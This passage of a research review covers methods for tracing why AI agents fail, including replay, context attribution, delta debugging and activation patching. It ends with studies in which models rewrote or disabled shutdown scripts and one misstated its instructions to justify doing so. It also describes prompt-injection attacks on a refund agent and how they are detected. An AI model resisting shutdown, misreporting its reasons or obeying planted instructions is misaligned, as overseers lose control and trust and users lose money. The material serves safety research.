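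The team also tested the shortcut of always choosing the last step. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last step but could still pick the action, a loss of 17.1 points (interval 6 to 28). When models freely chose the last step, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly because the run lacked only one final action. The other failures need an earlier change, so the shortcut works poorly here.

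### One step apart

The models disagreed most about a run in which an agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries. The agent issued its last refund (€2.66) at step 42, sent an email at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The only fault the check found was a missing or incomplete email to the customer.

| Chosen step | Replacement | Success with the replacement | Success with the placebo | Score |
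|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A better email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | A better email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | A refund of €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |

Nine models replaced the email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead increased the refund, which the agent had issued one step before the email, and this made the run worse. The check had found nothing wrong with the original refund, so the increase introduced a new error, and the agent had no way to take the money back. When the original refund was left in place, the agent wrote a new email and got it right in three of five continuations.

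The score of −60 is a rough estimate. With five continuations on each side, scores can only move in steps of 20 points. Three successes out of five could easily come from an agent that succeeds 40% or 80% of the time, so the true loss could be about 40 or 80 points. The zero successes on the other side follow from the wrong refund, so more continuations would hardly change them.

A tester who compared the chosen steps with a label and allowed an error of one step would have accepted both step 42 and step 43. In replay, one diagnosis repaired the run and the other damaged it. Replay also gives credit for step 34, an order lookup nine steps before the faulty email, because the information from it helped the agent later.

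### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening in time

Canale and Soulis also asked models to supervise runs as they happened. The supervisor saw each irreversible action before the agent carried it out and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing afterwards and +30.6 as a live supervisor, a difference of 14.5 points (interval 5 to 23). The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference. How well a model diagnoses failures may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can prevent them.

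### A repair is not always the original cause

Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A tester can repair the run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by entering the correct amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs because an operator mainly needs a correction that works. But a developer who wants to prevent the same failure in other runs needs to know that the agent skipped the policy. Canale and Soulis recommend adding labels for questions like the developer's.

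The replacement action can also do part of the agent's work. If the diagnosing model calculates the correct refund and issues it, the run may succeed because that model is better at arithmetic. The diagnosing model's score then shows that it can solve the problem at that step, but gives much less evidence about why the original agent failed.

The choice of measure affects which model looks best. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step most popular among the other models. GPT-6 Astra came first, doing so in 87% of runs, but it came eighth on causal repair. The two rankings correlated only moderately (0.43). Since the differences in causal repair were not significant, this comparison is only suggestive.

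The 62 failures are also an unusual sample. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of them, and all 62 involve late deliveries or recalls. In OpsWorld, the same action in the same state always gives the same result, so the team could check each restored run exactly, which is not possible with live websites or real customers.

Stronger agents may produce few failures that suit this method. The team tried to collect more failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of the late-delivery tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that recurred when the agent tried again. When they restarted those three runs, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none qualified. If a placebo succeeds 80% of the time, a repair can add at most 20 points, and five continuations are too few to measure a gain that small.

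## Which part of the context made the agent act?

Once a developer knows that the refund agent went wrong when it decided to pay, they need to find out which feature of the user or the environment led to that decision. They can then choose whether to reword the shop's policy, remove a tool, correct an order record or filter customers' messages.

The tester first lists the features that might matter, such as the planted sentence, the customer's claims about themselves, the order record, the wording of the policy and the available tools. The tester then restores the state from just before the decision, changes only one feature and collects many continuations. After doing this for each feature, the tester changes features in combination, because some may matter only together.

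### Six questions about agents in grid worlds

Déletang and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, worked through this method with small trained agents in grid worlds, simple games in which an agent moves one square at a time. Their simulator can rewind a run to any point, change something and let the agent continue. The team watched each agent to form hypotheses, wrote these down as a causal model and estimated the probabilities from repeated runs, usually 1,000. They asked six questions:

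| Question | What the testers changed |
|---|---|
| Does the agent follow the reward, or something that accompanies it? | The reward's position and the type of floor |
| Does the agent remember a cue, or store it in its surroundings? | The agent's position partway through the run |
| Does the agent succeed wherever the reward is? | The reward's position |
| What would the agent have done if the other gate had been open? | Nothing, because a model of similar agents supplied the answer |
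| Which of two agents leads, and which imitates? | One agent's move |
| Does a closed door make the agent fetch a key, and does the key bring the reward? | The door, and whether the agent took the key |

For the first question, the agent had to find a pill at the end of the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze. One type of floor (grass or sand) always accompanied a pill on the left, and the other always accompanied a pill on the right. Two agents found the pill almost every time, so watching them revealed no difference. The testers then varied the pill's position and the floor independently:

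| How often the agent went left | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, in the original mazes | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Testers put the pill on the left, with either floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Testers laid the floor that used to accompany a left-hand pill | 99.6% | 51.5% |

Agent A was following the floor. It had trained only in mazes where the floor and the pill matched, while agent B had trained with all four combinations. The second row comes from an adjustment formula, which averages over the floor types as they occur overall:

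$$P(\text{left}\mid do(\text{pill left}))=\sum_{\text{floor}}P(\text{floor})\,P(\text{left}\mid\text{pill left, floor}).$$

Here "left" means the agent chose the left arm, and "pill left" means the pill was in the left arm. Agent A nearly always went left on one floor and rarely on the other, so its average rate of going left is close to half.

A real cause can also fail to show up in logs. In another game, the reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and the agent needed a key to open it. One agent reached the reward in 97.4% of runs with the key and 98.9% of runs without it. The key looked irrelevant because this agent almost never skipped it when the door was closed. In the causal model, forcing the agent to go without the key lowered its success rate to 49.7%.

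An agent with no internal memory passed a test that required it to remember a cue, apparently by walking along the wall on the correct side. After the testers pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in 10.7% of runs with one cue and 0.4% with the other. An agent with internal memory still succeeded in 99.6% of runs. A language-model agent that keeps a to-do list in a file may similarly depend on its surroundings, so a tester who edits the file may also erase what the agent was using to remember its task.

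Déletang and colleagues say the hard part is thinking of the right hypotheses and experiments. The floor was easy to spot in a small maze, but they don't expect it to be this easy in general, and they see no clear way to automate the work. They also give no uncertainty ranges for their probabilities.

### Editing a game while an agent plays it

*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that a tester can pause at any moment, edit the game's state and resume. The standard Atari test environment did not allow this, so nobody could properly check popular claims about what game-playing agents had learned.

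One such claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Trained agents often opened a tunnel through the bricks and sent the ball through it, which looked like a strategy. Tosch and colleagues tested an agent on boards where a single brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel, and varied the tunnel's position. The agent cleared one central column very quickly but took much longer to clear most other bricks. It hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

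Another test used an agent trained on Amidar, a maze game with enemies. When the enemies started close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well because it used its jump button to get past them. With the button disabled but the enemies in their usual starting positions, it did about as well as before. With both changes, it died quickly unless the enemies followed the fixed paths it had seen in training. The agent had apparently memorised those paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies.

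Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used Toybox to check explanations based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

In Breakout, a map's highlighting of the tunnel seemed to confirm that the agent was aiming at it, but the highlighting did not follow the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle. In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The team changed the score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or replacing it with random numbers. The highlighting stayed almost the same, while the agent's results got worse by different amounts. Changes in highlighting correlated only weakly with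 changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, which a tester should then check by experiment.

### Finding out what an agent can do

In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, Verma and Srivastava (2021) automate the choice of experiments. Their program gives the agent a starting state and a plan to carry out in a simulator, then receives the number of steps completed and the final state. From many such results, it works out what conditions each action requires and what the action changes.

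Suppose a delivery robot has only driven from blue depots. A program that learns from logs may infer that the robot can leave only from blue depots. A program that interrogates the robot can start it at a depot of another colour, find that it still drives away, and discard the colour condition.

Verma and Srivastava prove that the resulting model is sound and complete, meaning that it contains every real causal relationship and no false ones. The proof assumes that the agent's rules never change, that the program has access to the whole state, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The user must also give the program a list of conditions, such as "the truck is at this depot". In ten standard planning domains, the program needed between 17 and 535 queries.

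A language-model agent does not meet these assumptions, because its actions vary from run to run and nobody can reduce a customer's message to a complete list of true-or-false conditions. Another problem is that the method identifies when an action is possible. The refund agent could always issue a refund, and the developer wants to know why it chose to.

### Removing passages from a language model's context

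With a language model, a tester can simply delete part of the text and see what changes. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a benchmark for tracing agents' actions to their causes, includes a leave-one-out score that does this for each part of a run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines the score for part $c_i$ as

$$s_i=\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid\tau)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid\tau\setminus\{c_i\}),$$

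where $\tau$ is everything the agent had in its context, $y$ is the recorded action and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. A high score means that the recorded action becomes much less likely without that part. The model only has to score the recorded action, so this is cheaper than collecting continuations, but the tester doesn't learn what the agent would have done instead.

Like any test that changes one thing at a time, leave-one-out misses duplicated causes. Two copies of the planted instruction could both score near zero.

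Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead delete many passages at once, at random. They record how likely the original response remains after each deletion and fit a simple model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response, $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ stays and 0 if it is removed, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because usually only a few passages matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98 deletions. Random deletion can also detect duplicated instructions, since some trials remove both copies.

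Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the method could find prompt injections. It gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. The tests covered single responses, but an agent may act on a planted instruction many steps after reading it.

Some tools look for the cause without running an experiment. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model reads the log of a failed run and works backwards from the final answer to the earliest source that conflicts with the correct one. A single reading costs one-sixteenth as much as examining each part separately. But the method relies mainly on the agent's written reasoning to show which sources it used, and experiments on blackmail have given reason to doubt such reasoning. A tester could treat the result as provisional and check it by deleting the named source.

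*TRACER* (2026), a different system, does run this kind of check on an agent with tools. The agent's context has limited room, so a learned policy decides how much of each tool's past output to keep. A second model predicts how much the agent's later costs would change if it kept one tool's output in full. To test the predictions, the researchers restored saved snapshots and continued the agent with and without that change, using three pairs of runs with matching random seeds. The predictions had the right direction in 84% of cases and identified 82% of the tools that were truly among the three most consequential. Since about one in six were wrong about the direction, a tester with a working snapshot has good reason to run the replay.

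### Shrinking a failing input

Delta debugging searches for a small part of an input that still causes the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt developed its best-known algorithm, ddmin, for ordinary software. According to *DDOR* (2026), ddmin tests pieces of a failing input, and also what remains after it removes a piece. The result is 1-minimal, which means removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear.

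Suppose a customer's message has eight sentences, and the agent wrongly issues a refund only if it reads both sentence 3 (the parcel arrived broken) and sentence 6 (the planted instruction). The algorithm first tries each half of the message. Neither half causes a refund, because each contains only one of the two sentences. The algorithm then removes smaller pieces, and the agent still issues the refund without sentences 1 and 2, and then without 7 and 8 as well. Finally, it removes sentences 4 and 5, which leaves 3 and 6.

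Researchers have begun to use this search on language models. *DDOR* applies it to harmless requests that models refuse, and reduces one to the phrase "create misleading and convincing hoaxes". *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut down the worked examples in a prompt. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies it to the descriptions an agent uses to choose a skill, removing clauses as long as the agent still picks the right one.

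According to *SkillReducer*, the method assumes that if a set of parts produces the behaviour, adding more parts will not stop it. Customers' messages can break this assumption, for instance if one sentence asks the agent to check with a supervisor before paying. The agent's behaviour can also vary by chance, so the tester could count a shortened message as failing only if, say, at least 20 of 100 continuations end in a refund.

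If either of two sentences is enough to cause the refund, the search keeps one and discards the other. If a developer then blocks only the sentence that was kept, the agent will still pay the refund.

The shortened input may also fail for a different reason than the original. *SEDCoT* (2026) gives the example of a program with one line that makes it crash on the input "abc" and another that makes it crash on "ab". The search shortens "abc" to "ab", which leads the developer to the wrong line. Similarly, an agent that receives only two sentences of a complaint might refund the wrong order because it can't tell which one the customer means. To avoid this, the tester can keep a shortened input only if the agent refunds the same order and amount as in the original failure.

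### Two features that matter only together

Here is an example with invented numbers. Some versions of a support agent have an override tool, which lifts the limit on refunds. Some customers claim to be the store manager. A tester collects 100 continuations for each combination and counts the wrong refunds:

| Invented counts | No override tool | Override tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Customer claims no special role | 4 | 5 |
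| Customer claims to be the manager | 5 | 62 |

Suppose the tester starts from the ordinary case, with no claim and no tool. Adding the claim raises the count from 4 to 5, and adding the tool does the same. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the tester concludes that neither feature matters. In fact, the claim adds 57 wrong refunds when the tool is available and only one when it isn't. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

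$$(62-5)-(5-4)=56.$$

A tester who starts from the failed run, where both features are present, will notice that both matter, because removing either one lowers the count from 62 to 5. Starting from a safe set-up is riskier. A company that switches off risky tools in its test environment would find customers' claims about their role harmless, then release the agent with the tools switched on.

A model that adds up effects can't represent this pattern. Fitted to all four percentages, it would add 29 points for the claim whether or not the tool is available. ContextCite's logarithmic scale doesn't solve the problem either. If the tester measured only the first three cells, adding the effects on that scale would predict a rate of about 6% for the fourth, not 62%.

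The computation needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, which require 102,400 continuations at 100 per combination. Testing only the starting case, each single change and each pair of changes requires 56 set-ups and 5,600 continuations. If none of the 45 pairs had a real interaction, about two would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the tester should repeat any promising result with new continuations. Testing pairs can also miss effects that require three or more changes together. For example, the Amidar agent died quickly only when the enemies started close by, moved in unfamiliar ways and could not be jumped over.

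### When the edit becomes a cause

Suppose the tester removes the override tool but forgets to remove the agent's instruction to use it for managers. The agent tries to call the missing tool, receives an error and passes the case to a person. Wrong refunds fall to zero, but partly because of an error that no customer would normally cause. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, meaning one that changes other relevant things along with the intended one. RePlay's transforms of recorded sensor data carried a similar risk, because the rest of the recording did not adjust to the change.

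Atrey and colleagues also object to edits that create inputs the environment could never produce. Many saliency maps are made by blurring or covering part of the screen, and an agent's response to such an image may reveal little about how it normally plays. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and let the game draw the screen. A tester of the refund agent can likewise change the order in the database and let the lookup tool return it, instead of typing over the record in the log. Each edit should also start from a fresh copy of the agent, because an agent with memory may carry the effects of one edit into the next.

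A customer's message has no underlying program that could regenerate it, so the tester has to write a believable alternative. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* limits the edits to a defined set of admissible prompts, which a language model may help write. In the example above, the tester could replace "I'm the store manager" with "I'm a regular customer", which keeps the sentence's place and approximate length. The tester could also try several wordings of each. A placebo edit would reword the claim to be the manager without changing its meaning. If the rewording alone lowered the count from 62 to 40, a similar fall after removing the claim would be weak evidence that the role mattered.

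Looking for naturally matched runs rarely avoids these problems. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web agents that sometimes try to use page elements that don't exist. The valid and mistaken actions could come from different websites, tasks and points in a run, so any difference between them might have had several causes. Restoring one run and editing it keeps all three the same, if the tester can restore the website as well as the conversation.

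## Can the cause be traced inside the network?

Once a tester knows that a line of text made the refund agent pay, they can look for where in the neural network that line took effect. One technique for this is called causal tracing. The tester looks for numbers that the model computes while choosing its next token, whereas tracing a cause through a trajectory means looking for a step or passage that a developer can read in the log. A more general name for the technique is activation patching, because the tester copies these internal numbers, or activations, from one run into another.

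### Restoring one activation at a time

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention part, $a$, brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, $m$, processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer.

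Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where the model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran the model three times on each fact:

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and a program saves every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
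- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program puts back one saved hidden state and lets the model compute the rest.

The indirect effect of a hidden state is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{IE}=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]-P_*[o],$$

where $o$ is the correct answer and $*$ marks a run with noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. The feed-forward contributions at that token had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States just before the answer also had strong effects, but this was unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

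Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the sentence.

### Noise or a matched prompt?

The result depends partly on how the tester corrupts the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, it replaced the subject with a similar one of the same length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of the feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with replacement, which hardly stood out. In another task, the two methods identified different attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer)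 as important.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes, so some components stop working as usual. One head that normally helps the model notice a repeated name appeared to harm the model's performance under noise. They therefore recommend replacement, but don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement even gave the sharper peak. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also reports a less stable pattern than Meng and colleagues found.

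### Two replays that differ in one word

Replay can supply the matched prompts that this method needs. Suppose the refund agent's context includes the line "A manager has approved this request." The tester restores the state just before the decision and makes a second copy that says "received" instead of "approved". Deleting the line would shift every later token, making the two runs harder to compare.

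Let $d$ be the model's score for starting a refund minus its score for starting a refusal. The tester copies one hidden state from the "approved" run into the "received" run and calculates

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{received}}}{d_{\text{approved}}-d_{\text{received}}}.$$

If $d$ is 3 with approval, −2 without it and 1 after patching, the recovery is $3/5=0.6$, so patching that one state was enough to reproduce 60% of the approval's effect. Copying the state from the run without approval into the run with approval shows whether removing the information it carries about approval prevents the refund.

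Patching experiments need controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses two. One replaces an activation with itself, which should change nothing. The other makes a random change of the same size as the patch, to check whether any disturbance that large would have had the same effect.

Ordinary logs rarely contain such pairs, because separate runs differ in many ways at once. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* tried to make pairs by removing the page element that a web agent had correctly chosen. The agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step.

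The log doesn't have to include activations, because the same model can compute them again from the same text. But the tester needs the exact text and access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models generally don't offer.

### Tracing the choice of a tool

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. They made 500 pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision. In the model Qwen3-8B, the first token of the reply shows which option the model chose.

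In early layers, the difference between the "write" and "discuss" requests was in the hidden state at the verb. By layer 24, it had moved to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Copying that one state from a "write" request into the matching "discuss" request made the model call a tool in all 200 test pairs.

Gong and colleagues then averaged the difference between the two kinds of request and tested it in longer customer-support conversations, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context. Adding the difference produced a tool call in 70.0% of turns where the agent would have answered in text. Subtracting it prevented 36.7% of tool calls. Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.5% of decisions. The effect carried over to realistic conversations but was weaker than in the selected pairs.

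They also found that the model was likely to call a tool even without the word "write". With a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 85%, mainly because the prompt included a template for tool calls. Verbs like "discuss" lowered it to 0.4%. Similarly, a refund agent could pay too readily because a restraint is missing, and a tester who looks only for something that triggers payments might overlook this.

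Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, changed which tool a model calls by editing its hidden states. They averaged the hidden states over two or three example requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages. This switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on which of eight models they used. It never worked for near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message". The edit changes only the first token of the reply, so it also can't switch between tools whose names start with the same token. When Wu and colleagues patched individual components across ten pairs of tools, two attention heads in the middle of Gemma 3 4B had the largest effects.

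Both teams simplified the decision. Gong and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, and in their main tests Wu and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply so that the tool's name came next. Many agents reason at length before they act, and the two runs can diverge while they do.

### Readable information may not control the action

A classifier can often find information in a hidden state that has little effect on what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test on up to 12 tokens at the end of an agent's written reasoning. The hidden states at those tokens predicted fairly well how settled the agent was on an action. But adding a direction associated with a particular action to the states led to that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction did. Replacing the entire state led to the intended action in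 20.8% of cases. Changing the written reasoning had a much stronger effect.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines how models distinguish a command they should obey from the same command in a text they should only summarise. Given a pair with one example of each, a classifier reading Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states would rank them correctly about 92% of the time, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer.

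The team then took 100 pairs of requests, one for a weather tool and one for a calculator. They copied only the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction separating commands from data. This switched 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22 and none at layers 8 to 16. The classifier could already detect the distinction at layers before the edits worked. Copying everything except that part switched 4% to 7% of choices in the later layers.

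Both requests in each pair were genuine commands, so they differed in the tool they needed but not in authority. The experiment shows that the model's choice of tool is sensitive to this direction, but not that the model chose a tool by judging authority.

The web-agent study also had difficulty explaining the errors it could predict. Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6% referred to page elements that didn't exist, and a classifier could partly predict these errors before the agent wrote anything. Patching showed that the list of available elements influenced the agent's choice, but not which property of the list caused the errors. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history, so corrupting the list did not change its decision.

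### When other components compensate

Removing parts of the network one at a time can hide a cause, as it can with parts of a prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains such results differently, arguing that later components always offset earlier ones to some degree and that deleting a component merely exposes this. If so, a tester could learn more by weakening the component gradually and measuring the response than by removing it completely.

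Testers can also change several components together, but this may still leave most errors uncorrected. In the web-agent study, the best combination strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened three feed-forward layers. It corrected only 8.9% of the invented elements and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. The researchers conclude that many components share the computation.

### The place to look and the place to edit

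After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues inserted new facts by changing the weights of a middle feed-forward layer. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this for 652 individual facts in another model, GPT-J. Editing layer 6 worked no better for facts that tracing had located there, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

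The editing method's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

They do not conclude that the tracing results are wrong. Tracing shows where information is present during a run, but an editor needs to know where a change will override that information, and an edit in one layer may override information from another. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes where a signal takes effect from where it originates, and proposes patching the model's weights to find the origin.

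An edit can also work without a full explanation. In the web-agent study, shifting the hidden state along one direction corrected 85% of the invented elements and spoiled 7% of valid actions. The edit lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the elements, so a developer would have to retest it after any such change.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one location at a time, while an attribution graph maps many of the influences on a single output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features inside the model and the candidate next tokens. Features are patterns of activation that another program has learned to detect, and people can interpret many of them. Weighted arrows show how much each node contributes to another.

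The graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, in which a program called a transcoder approximates each feed-forward layer as a combination of a few active features. The replacement also keeps the attention pattern fixed (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025). A graph of the refund decision might therefore show that information from the planted sentence reached the output, but not why the model attended to that sentence. Researchers treat the arrows as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the real model. Gong and colleagues ran this kind of test on transcoder features, though without a full graph. When they removed the five features that most strongly suppressed tool calls, the call rate on "discuss" requests rose from zero to 25.5%.

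Long runs make graphs hard to read because every token adds nodes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step of written reasoning. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) makes the graph smaller by averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation, and checks the graph's arrows by intervention. Its experiments focus on conversations between people and an assistant. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents' complete trajectories, but it uses a separate model to extract features from the text and looks for correlations. Its results can therefore suggest what to test, but can't locate a cause inside the agent.

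### From one decision to a whole run

Yu and colleagues came closest to tracing a longer run. Using AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, they paired runs of the same task in which the agent either obeyed or resisted a planted command. When they copied one hidden state from a run where the agent obeyed into one where it resisted, just before the next action, the agent carried out the command in 65.4% of cases, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for control changes. Copying in the other direction lowered the rate to 15.2% in runs where the agent had originally obeyed.

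This shows that the state at one decision can affect how the run ends, but not which difference between the two runs mattered, because the copied state contained all of them. In longer runs, a single edit in the later layers became less effective, but repeating the edit or applying it to the whole passage reduced obedience. The command stays in the agent's context, so it can influence every later decision.

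None of these studies follows a cause through the network from one decision to the next. Once patching changes an action, the two runs diverge, so a tester would have to restore and pair each later decision separately.

It is also unclear how much internal evidence adds to a careful reading of the log. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a proposed change would alter another model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three interpretability tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The researchers caution that their test is only a proxy for the tools' usefulness. The tools also only read activations, so the result doesn't show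 whether patching would have helped.

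## What has replay shown about why models misbehave?

A shop whose agent pays wrong refunds mainly wants the refunds to stop. When a model disables its own off switch or threatens someone, people also want to know what it was trying to achieve. There are four common explanations:

- The model has a stable aim of its own, such as staying in operation.
- Its instructions conflict, or don't cover the situation.
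- It is under pressure to finish a task, and a rule is in the way.
- It believes that the situation is a test or a puzzle and looks for the expected solution.

All four can produce the same log, but they make different predictions about what happens when a tester changes the scenario. Here are rough predictions for a model that blocks a shutdown in the middle of a task:

| Explanation | Instructions put shutdown first | Shutdown comes after the task | Shutdown is permanent |
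|---|---|---|---|
| Aim to keep running | Resistance may continue | Resistance continues | Resistance increases |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | No change |
| Pressure to finish | Resistance falls but may continue | Resistance stops | Little change |
| Belief in a puzzle | Depends on what the model now thinks the puzzle is | Same | Same |

The puzzle explanation is the hardest to test because it can fit almost any result.

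### Palisade's shutdown tests

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down. Some rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, lists the results of an early round with 100 runs per model. Some runs included the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down" and others left it out:

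| Model | Sabotaged shutdown without the instruction | Sabotaged shutdown with it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 7 |
| codex-mini | 30 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 |

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, sabotaged the shutdown once with the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

Critics pointed out that Palisade had told the models both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Palisade then wrote four clearer prompts. In one, it told the model to accept the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and in the strongest, it added that this instruction took priority over all others. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the script. With one of these prompts, codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs.

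That figure is higher than the 12 in 100 from the early round, even though the instruction was clearer. Palisade had also made other small changes to the set-up, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the clearer wording. The change that increased resistance most was moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

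Palisade also asked the models to explain their actions. Many acknowledged the sabotage and gave the need to finish the task as the reason. But one responded that the developer had told it to override the shutdown, when the actual instruction was the opposite.

### The same test with other instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, re-examine a Palisade scenario in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Palisade had not yet released its code, so they rebuilt the scenario from its published transcripts. They checked the rebuilt version by confirming that Palisade's original prompts still produced strong resistance.

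In their version, the model fetches each maths problem with a command. The third problem arrives with a notice that the next use of the command will shut the model down. Accepting the shutdown means using the command again immediately. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
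| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the task | 100% |

In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs each.

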